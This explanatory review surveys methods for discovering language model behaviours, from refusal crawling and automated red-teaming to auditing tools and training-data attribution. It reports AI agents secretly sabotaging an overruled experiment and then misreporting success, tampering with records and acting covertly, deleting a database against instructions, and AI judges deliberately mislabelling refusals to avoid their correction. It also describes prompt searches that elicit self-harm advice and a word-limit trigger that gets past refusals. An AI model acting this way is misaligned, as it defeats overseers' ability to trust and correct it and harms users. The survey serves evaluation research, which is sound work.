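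Both methods missed the same six topics. Four involve treating the model as a person: expressing curiosity, asking for recommendations, sharing a challenge and describing a dream. The other two are limits on style and length, and questions that nobody can answer. Unlike fraud, none of these is a specific subject. People ask for recommendations about novels, restaurants and lawyers, for example, so a model is unlikely to list "recommendations" as a forbidden topic.

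An early version of the crawler did worse on refusals of this type because it inserted each term into a stock question. Having the model write realistic requests helped, but a list of subjects is still a poor way to describe such refusals. Joad and colleagues studied 11 kinds of non-compliance and labelled the prompts for each by subject. Every kind included many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

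A more basic limitation of the test is that its 36 topics are the ones the developers trained Tulu-3 to refuse, which may differ from what the model actually refuses. It may answer some requests on those topics and refuse others that the training data never mentioned. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, saw censorship spread beyond the training data when they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, as well as more questions on other topics that are politically sensitive in China. A recall of 0.83 therefore measures how well the crawler reconstructed the training list, which is only part of what refusal discovery aims for.

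### Can a model predict its own refusals?

Asking the model what it refuses worked almost as well as crawling on Tulu-3, but this method relies on the model's answers being accurate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested how accurately four larger models could predict their own refusals. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive subjects, including drugs, and each came in three wordings.

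Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse a request 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Llama often predicted refusals that didn't happen. All four were less accurate on requests they refused only sometimes. On requests they refused 20 to 40% of the time, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 77.8%.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but the experiment could hardly have found a rate in that range. It used only three wordings per request, so the rate would nearly always be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The result is therefore little evidence that the crawler's 50% cut-off rarely matters.

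The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which the model declines one part of a request and helps with another. Counting only full refusals reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

Refusals are also becoming harder to recognise automatically. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A refusal may even look like a technical fault, and a program that logged only the error message would miss it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent summarising the study by Rager and colleagues broke off mid-sentence with a refusal in Chinese and the message "An unknown error occurred".

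Even a model that predicted its refusals perfectly would need someone to supply the requests. Gondil's method could save a tester from running thousands of prompts, but it wouldn't reveal a subject the tester had overlooked.

### What four models refused

Rager and colleagues crawled four models whose refusal training was undisclosed: Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models built from Llama. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, by training on answers from its much larger R1 model, a process called distillation. The second, R1-1776-70B, is a version from the search company Perplexity that was meant to be free of Chinese political censorship. The choice of models was limited because the crawler needs prefilling. Anthropic allowed this for Claude at the time, but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not allow it for theirs.

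All four models refused requests about human trafficking, harassment, weapons and self-harm. According to the paper's comparison, DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused the category "Drug and Substance Use", while Llama, Haiku and the tested version of R1-1776 did not.

This doesn't mean that those three would explain how to make methamphetamine. Each model wrote its own test requests, which could have been about side effects or how to quit. The results also depend on how terms were grouped. The summary records R1-1776 as not refusing drug topics, but the model's raw list includes "Illegal activities or substances". A tester who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a particular drug would do better to ask the model repeatedly than to consult the list.

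The models differed much more clearly on political topics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused to discuss subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, all of which Llama and Haiku discussed. The crawler found this whole area of refusals, which asking DeepSeek-R1-70B what it refused had missed. This is better evidence for the crawler than its small advantage on Tulu-3.

However, later measurements make it unclear how often DeepSeek-R1-70B refuses such questions. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that the full R1 censored but three models from other companies did not flag as harmful. The distilled 70B model censored only about 15 of them (0.15%). *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) left the same model out of its experiments because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the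 full R1.

These findings may be compatible. The crawler searches for whatever a model refuses, and many of the terms it found were in Chinese and were tested with Chinese requests. Naseh and colleagues used English prompts selected for a different model. DeepSeek-R1-70B might refuse Chinese requests about Taiwan and answer nearly all English ones, though confirming this would require running the same questions in both languages. In any case, an entry for "Taiwan" on the crawler's list is a poor estimate of how often the model would refuse a user.

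The list also can't show whether anyone intended a refusal. When a Chinese company's model refuses questions about Chinese politics, the explanation is obvious, but for a less familiar topic an outsider would need the training data to tell a deliberate policy from a side effect of training.

### The "decensored" model

Perplexity had tested R1-1776 before the crawl. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes a multilingual set of more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and judge models assessed whether the model evaded the question or gave a sanitised answer, and Perplexity concluded that the model was "uncensored".

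Rager and colleagues nevertheless found refusals in a compressed version of R1-1776-70B. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit version refused none. For example, the 8-bit version refused a plain request to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, which the 16-bit version answered.

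A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the uncompressed model during development but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues later reported no censored answers when they sent their 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service, which makes sense if they ran the test after the fix.

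The Perplexity case is stronger evidence for testing the exact version of a model that customers use than for using a crawler. Even a change made only to save memory can bring back refusals that developers trained away. Rager and colleagues present the case as evidence that a crawler can find what a fixed test misses. The crawler did find the refusals, but Perplexity would probably have found them too by running its own test on the 8-bit version, since any test of Chinese political censorship would ask about Tiananmen Square.

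### Thought suppression

In many of DeepSeek-R1-70B's refusals, the chain of thought also ended as soon as it began. Rager and colleagues call this "thought suppression". *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) uses the same term for this behaviour in a smaller distilled version of R1.

Rager and colleagues tested whether thought suppression could identify refusals in a balanced set of 300 responses. It occurred in 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the responses with thought suppression were refusals (a precision of 0.60). If exactly half of the 300 were refusals, thought suppression appeared in about 144 of the 150 refusals and about 96 of the 150 other responses. The non-refusals with thought suppression included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the official positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

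They also tested whether thought suppression causes refusals, by forcing an empty chain of thought on 100 harmless questions that the model would normally answer. It refused only three, including one about types of tea. To look for a smaller effect, they compared the model's raw scores for starting its answer with "Sorry" or "Okay":

S = [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] with thought suppression / [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] with normal reasoning

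The ratio was 3.43 ± 1.21, which the paper presents as a greater tendency to refuse. This holds only if "Sorry" already scored higher than "Okay" with normal reasoning. If it scored lower, a ratio above 1 would mean a weaker tendency to refuse. The three actual refusals are easier to interpret, and suggest that thought suppression is rarely enough to make the model refuse a harmless question. The experiment didn't test whether suppression has a larger effect on sensitive questions.

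### What happens when the model answers

A list of refusals would omit the long answers that followed Party positions, and those answers are the main form of censorship in the full R1. Of the 10,030 censored responses that Naseh and colleagues collected, only 2.7% were open refusals. In the rest, the model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. The researchers had already identified all these responses as censored, so the 2.7% figure doesn't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general.

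A model can also censor by omission. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard censorship", meaning refusal, from "soft censorship", in which a model answers but leaves things out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined R1's responses on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case shown, the chain of thought contained more keywords related to the prompt than the final answer did. Shorter answers tend to contain fewer keywords, so the count alone doesn't prove suppression, but the answers also left out politically sensitive points that the model had just written in its chain of thought.

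Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 90 questions about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so at least some of the falsehoods were not due to ignorance. Ten ordinary answers per question from one small model yielded 26% of the relevant facts. After the researchers fine-tuned that model on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, the figure rose to 73%. These rates are not typical of Qwen's answers, because the researchers chose questions that the models answered badly and preferred those that sometimes produced lies over those that the models always refused.

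The same limitation applies to subjects other than Chinese politics. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models from American and Chinese companies about 400 books, half of which had faced formal challenges in American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 responses were refusals. But answers about the challenged books contained warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often than answers about the other books. Some of these warnings were probably reasonable, since about 65% of the challenged books contained sexual content, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone would have to read the answer and know the book to tell whether a particular warning was justified.

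## Can automated prompting find behaviours that testers did not anticipate?

A tester has to send prompts and read the replies to find out what a model does when it answers, and a program can do both much faster than a person. Automated searches have found many prompts that make models behave badly and that a human would probably never have tried. But somebody had usually described that kind of bad behaviour in advance, because the program needs a description to detect success.

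### Finding the prompt and judging the reply

A search has to find a prompt that brings out the behaviour, which is hard because there are practically unlimited possible prompts and most of them lead to an ordinary answer. It also has to recognise the behaviour in the reply. This is difficult because a judge model must apply a written description to thousands of replies, including some that the description's author never imagined.

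In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. They found, for example, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The researchers still chose what to test, and the questions did not change in response to the answers.

Later methods do use the answers to improve the prompts.

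### Training a model to write the prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts meant to make another model, the target, produce a particular response. The target in most of their experiments was Llama-3.1 8B.

The researchers first used the fact that getting a response from a prompt is much easier than working out a prompt from a response. In one experiment, they gave the target model a million passages of web text and recorded how it continued each one. They then trained the investigator model to predict each passage from its continuation. The investigator learned to write prompts on the right subject, but the target was still not very likely to give the desired response.

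In the next stage, preference training, the investigator wrote several prompts for the same response, and the researchers calculated how likely the target was to give that response after each one. They then trained the investigator to favour the prompt in each pair that made the response more likely. The prompts became more effective but also more alike. Some investigators learned to do little more than tell the target to repeat the desired words, such as "over the lazy dog", which works but only shows that the target can repeat text.

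To get more variety, Li and colleagues ran the preference training several times and penalised prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. The reward for a prompt x, when the desired response is y, was

reward = log p_target(y | x) − λ × log p_earlier(x | y)

Here p_target(y | x) is the probability that the target gives response y to prompt x, p_earlier(x | y) is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written x when given y, and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. Once an investigator has learned to write "repeat after me", that prompt scores much lower in the next round, so the next investigator has to try something else, such as starting the sentence about the fox and letting the target finish it. On web text, a mixture of the investigators from all four rounds did slightly worse on average than the first round's investigator alone, but its best prompts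 were better.

A tester rarely knows the exact words of a bad answer in advance. Li and colleagues therefore also let the investigator work from a rubric, a written description of what counts as the behaviour. One model wrote a response that fitted the rubric, and another looked for a prompt that would produce that response. They tried this with 3,600 rubrics based on common misconceptions and 3,804 based on symptoms in a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts allowed per rubric, the full method succeeded on 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the symptoms.

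These figures are less impressive than they look. An investigator trained only through the first stage already succeeded on 82% and 76%, so the later stages added only a few points. The target and the judge were also the same model, Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct. Some of the successes are questionable too. Under one rubric, the target had to agree that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person passage by someone who had just been bitten, and the target accepted the premise and explained how vampire saliva alters DNA. This fits the rubric, but most readers would call it fiction rather than a factual error.

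### Rewarding a search before it succeeds

A search guided by a judge's scores needs some prompts to score better than others. If a behaviour is so rare that every prompt fails to elicit it, the scores are all the same and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Such behaviours can still matter because, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out, a model in use handles far more examples than an evaluation covers.

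In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced a way around this called the propensity bound. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the method samples responses from a modified version of the target model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts the reward according to how likely the original model is to give the same responses.

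Suppose, with invented numbers, that the modified version gives a worrying reply half the time, and that the original is 100,000 times less likely to give it. The prompt earns a very small reward. If the investigator rewords the prompt and the original becomes only 10,000 times less likely to give the reply, the reward goes up. The investigator can therefore measure progress even though the original model has never shown the behaviour. This requires access to the probabilities that the original assigns to a given text, which companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal.

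3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, describes the result as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses fit a description in ordinary language. A high value is therefore good evidence that a prompt brings out the behaviour, but a low value is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the true rate could be well above the bound.

Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

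### WeirdChat

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which Transluce released in July 2026, is the largest public collection of results from this kind of search. It covers six models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. It contains more than 175,000 transcripts and over 1,300 patterns, each a group of similar prompts that lead to the same behaviour.

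The search for prompts used two methods. The white-box method uses the model's internals to evolve prompts step by step toward a behaviour. The black-box method generates a very large number of prompts and tests them all. Both methods searched for behaviours that a single user message could bring out, and Gemma 4 31B judged the replies.

Some of the findings are harmless. Models made up a name for the user or said they had a physical body. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous. When a user asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, Nemotron 3 Ultra described one that involved serious self-injury. One of the Qwen models told a seriously ill user who was worried about the cost of his care that he should end his life, and in the same reply gave him the number of a crisis line.

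None of these users asked for anything that a model is supposed to refuse, but their prompts aren't necessarily typical of what people write. The user who wanted a ritual asked for something physical instead of a handshake or a signed paper. In another case, Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who asked how to clean grout, but the user's message described the scrubbing in words that could also be read as sexual. A search changes its prompts in whatever way raises the score, so we should expect it to add hints like these.

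After grouping the prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. This matters because a search keeps the prompts that worked, and some worked by luck. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing a bad reply. About ten will appear to work, and anyone who looked only at those ten replies would think the prompts always succeed. Sampling many new responses to those ten prompts would show that they succeed about 1% of the time.

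The behaviours in WeirdChat occur in between 1% and nearly all of the responses to particular kinds of prompt. How often users see a behaviour also depends on how many people write similar prompts.

### When the search exploits the judge

An early version of the self-harm rubric in WeirdChat counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit rubric flaws like this, especially when the behaviour is hard to find.

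Even an unguided search would have this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model recommends self-harm in one reply out of 100,000, and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Out of a million replies, the judge will flag about ten real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A guided search makes the problem worse because it produces more prompts like those that scored well. If replies about ice packs score well, the search will soon produce prompts about sprained ankles.

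Chowdhury and colleagues wrote each rubric as a series of yes/no questions and revised it over several rounds, until the judge consistently agreed with a person. In each round, the person read transcripts that the search had found and marked whether they showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed, a language model rewrote the rubric to fit the person's labels.

*Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay from Transluce, likewise argues more generally that rubric developers should look at concrete examples of a model's behaviour, since these often reveal exceptions that are hard to foresee.

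This procedure is probably better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases. The search favours transcripts that score well under the draft rubric. A harmful reply that the rubric fails to cover scores badly, so the search moves away from it and the person is unlikely to see it. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six tested models, so it might overlook faults in its own replies.

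### Were the behaviours unanticipated?

The searches behind WeirdChat looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, misrepresentation of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation, all of which developers have worried about for years. They already knew, for example, that a model might encourage self-harm, but the search showed that it might do so when asked about friendship.

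The testers, then, mostly failed to anticipate the triggers rather than the kinds of behaviour. Finding those triggers is still valuable, because a developer who knows only that a model might encourage self-harm will test it on messages about self-harm, and may find that it responds well. The answer in Russian comes closest to a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought of, as it doesn't clearly belong to any of the five categories, but the judge could count it only once a rubric described it.

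A search can miss behaviours that testers haven't thought to look for. According to *BLOOM-WILT*, a 2026 project on automated auditing, training meant to shape ChatGPT's personality gave it a habit of bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. The project tested four small models for the same habit, as a harmless comparison with more serious behaviours. This test was possible because the habit had already come to light in ChatGPT; nobody would have written a rubric for it before then.

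Testers can depend less on a list of bad behaviours by describing good behaviour and counting any departure from it. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a specification of the character a model should have. Its method searches for categories of user query that lead the model to violate the specification, rather than for individual prompts. A category covers many prompts, so real users are more likely to write a query that falls into it than to type one exact string. This approach would probably catch more kinds of misbehaviour than a rubric for self-harm, but it would still miss a habit that the specification doesn't rule out.

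### Behaviours that take several turns

WeirdChat covers only replies to a single message, and some behaviours appear only in longer conversations. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes one such behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In the sample transcripts, the model tries to solve a number puzzle, fails, and apologises when the user challenges it. As the failures add up, its replies express more distress.

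A judge model scored how much distress each reply expressed, with a score of 5 or 6 covering statements of deep frustration. By the fifth turn, 34.2% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or more, compared with 20.3% for Phi-4-MM-IT. Phi's most extreme replies broke down into garbled text, while Gemma's remained grammatical. The scores don't show that either model feels anything. The behaviour builds up over the conversation, so a search that stops after one reply could easily miss it.

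Conversations in a company's app may also differ from those in automated tests, which normally reach a commercial model through its API, a connection meant for software. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations, and the study found large differences between the two settings. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less likely than ChatGPT-4o to flatter the user and reinforce delusions. The sizes of these differences are uncertain with only 56 conversations, but the results are a reason to check important findings in the product that people use.

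### Measuring a behaviour that already has a name

Anthropic has released two tools for automated conversations of this kind. One of them, Petri, is for exploring. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation, and an investigator agent acts it out with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. The agent can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that, with 111 seed instructions and 14 models, the tool brought out behaviours including deception, undermining of human oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

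Bloom is for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. An agent reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays through each scenario with the target.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

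The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out long-running sabotage when told to, trying to avoid being shut down or replaced, and favouring themselves when judging between options. They ran 100 conversations three times for each combination of model and behaviour.

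To check that the rates were meaningful, the researchers instructed models to show ten different quirks and compared each one with the same model without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the quirks. It failed for self-promotion, and the researchers had to read the transcripts to learn why. The ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, which is probably the most unexpected finding in the study.

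The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed fairly well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86). The scores also depended heavily on which model conducted the conversations. For example, one quirk was a tendency to grow steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the average scores with and without this quirk differed by about one point, compared with about six points when other models did. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

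*BLOOM-WILT* shows that a more intensive search can change the results. Its version of Bloom revises its approach based on the scores of earlier conversations. It also shifts the target model's word choices toward those the model would make if told to show the behaviour, but excludes words the model would be very unlikely to choose without that instruction. This version gave higher scores than ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed which models looked safest. Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum.

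The 100% does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in every such conversation. *BLOOM-WILT* checks that each reply is about as probable as the model's normal replies, but replies that encourage self-harm can still be rare as a group, just as winning lottery numbers are rare even though each is as likely to be drawn as any losing number. The method is therefore better for collecting examples than for estimating rates. Like Bloom, it cannot test scenarios that the investigator cannot come up with.

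### Harmful actions on harmless instructions

An agent with access to files and programs can do damage without saying anything objectionable. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior* describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit ignored repeated instructions and deleted a startup's database during a code freeze, wiping records for over a thousand companies.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) introduces AutoElicit, a program that searches for harmless instructions that lead computer-operating agents to cause harm. It repeatedly rewords an instruction based on what the agent did in response, while keeping the instruction harmless and realistic. The researchers report finding harmful behaviour in leading agents this way, which shows that a user can get a harmful result without intending harm. Because the program actively searches for harm, its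 success rate would be a poor estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour by 14 models from six companies. They thought of situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, ran them as simulations, and read the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they repeated the scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models, and GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes. In one of their four case studies, models coached people to disclose confidential information. Two others involved sabotage and fraud.

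In the sabotage scenario, the agent works on a research project at an AI company. According to the records it reads, it has objected to an experiment on another model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro zeroed out a file of values that the experiment needed, so that the training would have no effect, and then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

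In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing startup has paid himself $35,000 and wants help hiding it from investors. GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records when he asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. Someone who tested only that last request would have seen the model refuse to help with fraud. In other runs, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn the investors without telling him.

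The table gives the results for six of the models, as numbers of runs out of 20.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Interfered but told the team | Tampered with records to hide fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the experiment but tampered with the records every time, so a model's result in one scenario does not reliably predict its result in another. Twenty runs also leave the rates very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20, and 0% to about 16% for none out of 20.

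Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. They developed the sabotage scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and adjusting the details in response to what those models did. A different version might have elicited more sabotage from DeepSeek. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output mentioned that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so there was little visible difference between the two groups, though there were too few runs to be sure.

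### Judges that give the wrong label

The remaining case study is the best example of a behaviour the researchers weren't looking for. While reading transcripts from other audits, Lynch and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, sometimes gave the wrong label when a Claude model had refused or delayed an experiment that would cause distress to fictional AI systems.

They then tested this directly with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction to help with such an experiment or to support mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no. In one version of the task, they also told the judge that developers would use transcripts marked "no" to train future models not to behave this way. Each judge gave 90 answers per version.

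Under these conditions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% of the time. When the instructions said instead that developers would train against transcripts labelled as compliant, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answers were the same, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the errors. In some cases, the judge wrote in its reasoning that the model had refused, then cited the training consequences to justify the false label.

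Judges from other companies made far fewer errors. GPT-5.5, which classified the sabotage and fraud runs, was wrong 11.1% of the time. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, and did not search as hard for subjects that might affect other judges.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose one. This is an improvement for automated searches because a program can detect a missing label and pass the transcript to a person, whereas a false label looks like any other result. Lynch and colleagues found the same kind of mislabelling in Petri's investigator agent when they asked it to finish an audit with a report and a label.

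## Can behaviours be found without saying in advance what to look for?

Testers can find some behaviours without describing them first, by looking for patterns in a model's training examples, in the answers that two versions of a model give to the same prompts, or in conversations with real users. Somebody still has to decide which patterns are a problem, and testers will miss a behaviour that leaves no pattern in their data.

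### Tracing a change to training examples

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which traced a trigger in Olmo 2 to its preference training, also explains how the researchers found the behaviour without knowing that it existed. They started with two saved versions of the model, one from just before preference training and one from just after. They took a random sample of prompts from real users and collected an answer to each prompt from both versions. They then ran both answers through the earlier version and recorded its internal activity as a vector (a list of numbers). The change in behaviour on a prompt p is

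v_change = a(p, new answer) − a(p, old answer)

where a is the internal activity averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Each training example d in this stage has a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the researchers could describe it in the same way:

v_example = a(p_d, preferred answer) − a(p_d, rejected answer)

This vector approximates the direction in which the example pushes the model. To see whether an example pushes in the direction of an observed change, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

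similarity = (v_change · v_example) / (|v_change| × |v_example|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means only their directions matter. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, if preference training made the model's greetings longer, a training example in which the preferred response has a longer greeting than the rejected one should have a high similarity to that change.

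The researchers put these similarities into a matrix, with a row for each user prompt and a column for each training example. A clustering algorithm then moved similar rows and similar columns next to each other, so related prompts and examples formed visible blocks. A person then read each block to work out what its prompts and examples had in common.

Two of the four blocks they describe were harmless. In one, the model had learned to put titles in bold. Across 500 prompts, its answers averaged 6.1 bold markers after preference training, up from 1.1 before. In the other, it had learned to give longer replies to short greetings such as "hello", averaging about 34 tokens instead of 20.

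The third block contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier version refused and the later version answered. In the matching training examples, which were contaminated, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. The fourth block contained correctly labelled examples, in which the refusal was the preferred answer, so their similarities to the same prompts were negative.

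Some of the prompts in the third block led the researchers to the trigger, a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. When a user added one to a harmful request, the later version sometimes answered the request. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 25% of the time. Without the added instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never did so. Users often add word limits, but safety tests usually present harmful requests without them. The harm can be mild, as in one of the paper's examples, where the model writes an angry message to somebody who wants a free lift.

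### Removing the bad examples

High similarity doesn't prove that a training example caused the behaviour, so the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. They averaged the change vectors from 150 prompts that brought out the behaviour and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to that average. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers after each change to the data.

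| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those 30,000 pairs | 1.66% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the answers in them reduced harmful answers by 78%. Removal had no measurable effect on the model's score on a set of maths problems. Swapping lowered that score from 72.5% to 68.2%, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, so the drop seems to come from reversing so many preferences rather than from correcting these particular ones.

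Twenty language models had written the training answers, and the researchers also checked which of them appeared most often in the highest-ranked pairs. Removing every pair that involved the top four models cut the rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a different ranking. Filtering by model could be a useful shortcut for a developer who can't inspect hundreds of thousands of pairs.

For the repair, the new ranking isn't clearly better than simpler ones. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, using a language model to rate the answers' toxicity worked better (3.48%, compared with 5.13%). The new ranking worked better at 30,000 pairs, and it cost about $30 instead of $500. The clustering is more valuable because it can lead developers to suspect that some training answers are toxic. Without that suspicion, they wouldn't pay for a language model to look for them.

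The method can only find changes that happened during the training stage under study, and only if the sampled prompts reveal them. The four blocks came from a sample of only 350, which would usually miss a rare behaviour. The method also needs the training data and the saved versions of the model, and Olmo is the only recent, competitive open family that comes with both. When the researchers repeated the analysis on Olmo 3, they found a cluster of harmful role-play requests for which preference training had raised the rate of harmful answers from 39.3% to 70.0%.

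### Comparing a model before and after a change

Someone who can't get the training data may still be able to run a model before and after a modification. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a program that compares the two versions in four steps:

1. It sorts prompts into groups by subject and collects answers to them from both versions.
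2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how they differ.
3. Another language model reads that description and a new answer, without being told which version wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original version. It does this for between 80 and 400 answers, half from each version.
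4. A statistical test checks whether the scores distinguish the versions, and a language model summarises the descriptions that pass.

The third step matters because a language model will describe a difference between almost any two sets of text. If the difference exists only by chance in the 20 answers it read, the description won't help to identify which version wrote a new answer. Pope and colleagues measure how much the description helps using the AUC, which is the probability that a random answer from the original version scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

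Testing many descriptions creates another problem. With the usual 5% threshold, about seven out of 135 descriptions would pass by luck even if the two versions were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each description, they calculate a p-value, which is the probability of scores that distinguish the versions at least this well if the description were useless. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest i for which

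p_i ≤ (i / m) × q

where m is the number of descriptions and q is 0.05. They accept that description and all those with smaller p-values. If only one of 135 descriptions is any good, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, but if 50 are good, the 50th needs only to be below about 0.0185. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false findings.

A description that passes can still be partly wrong, because descriptions often combine several differences in tone and content, and one may be enough to identify the answers. Pope and colleagues treat an accepted description as evidence that the versions differ, but don't assume that every clause is accurate.

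### Tests of the comparison

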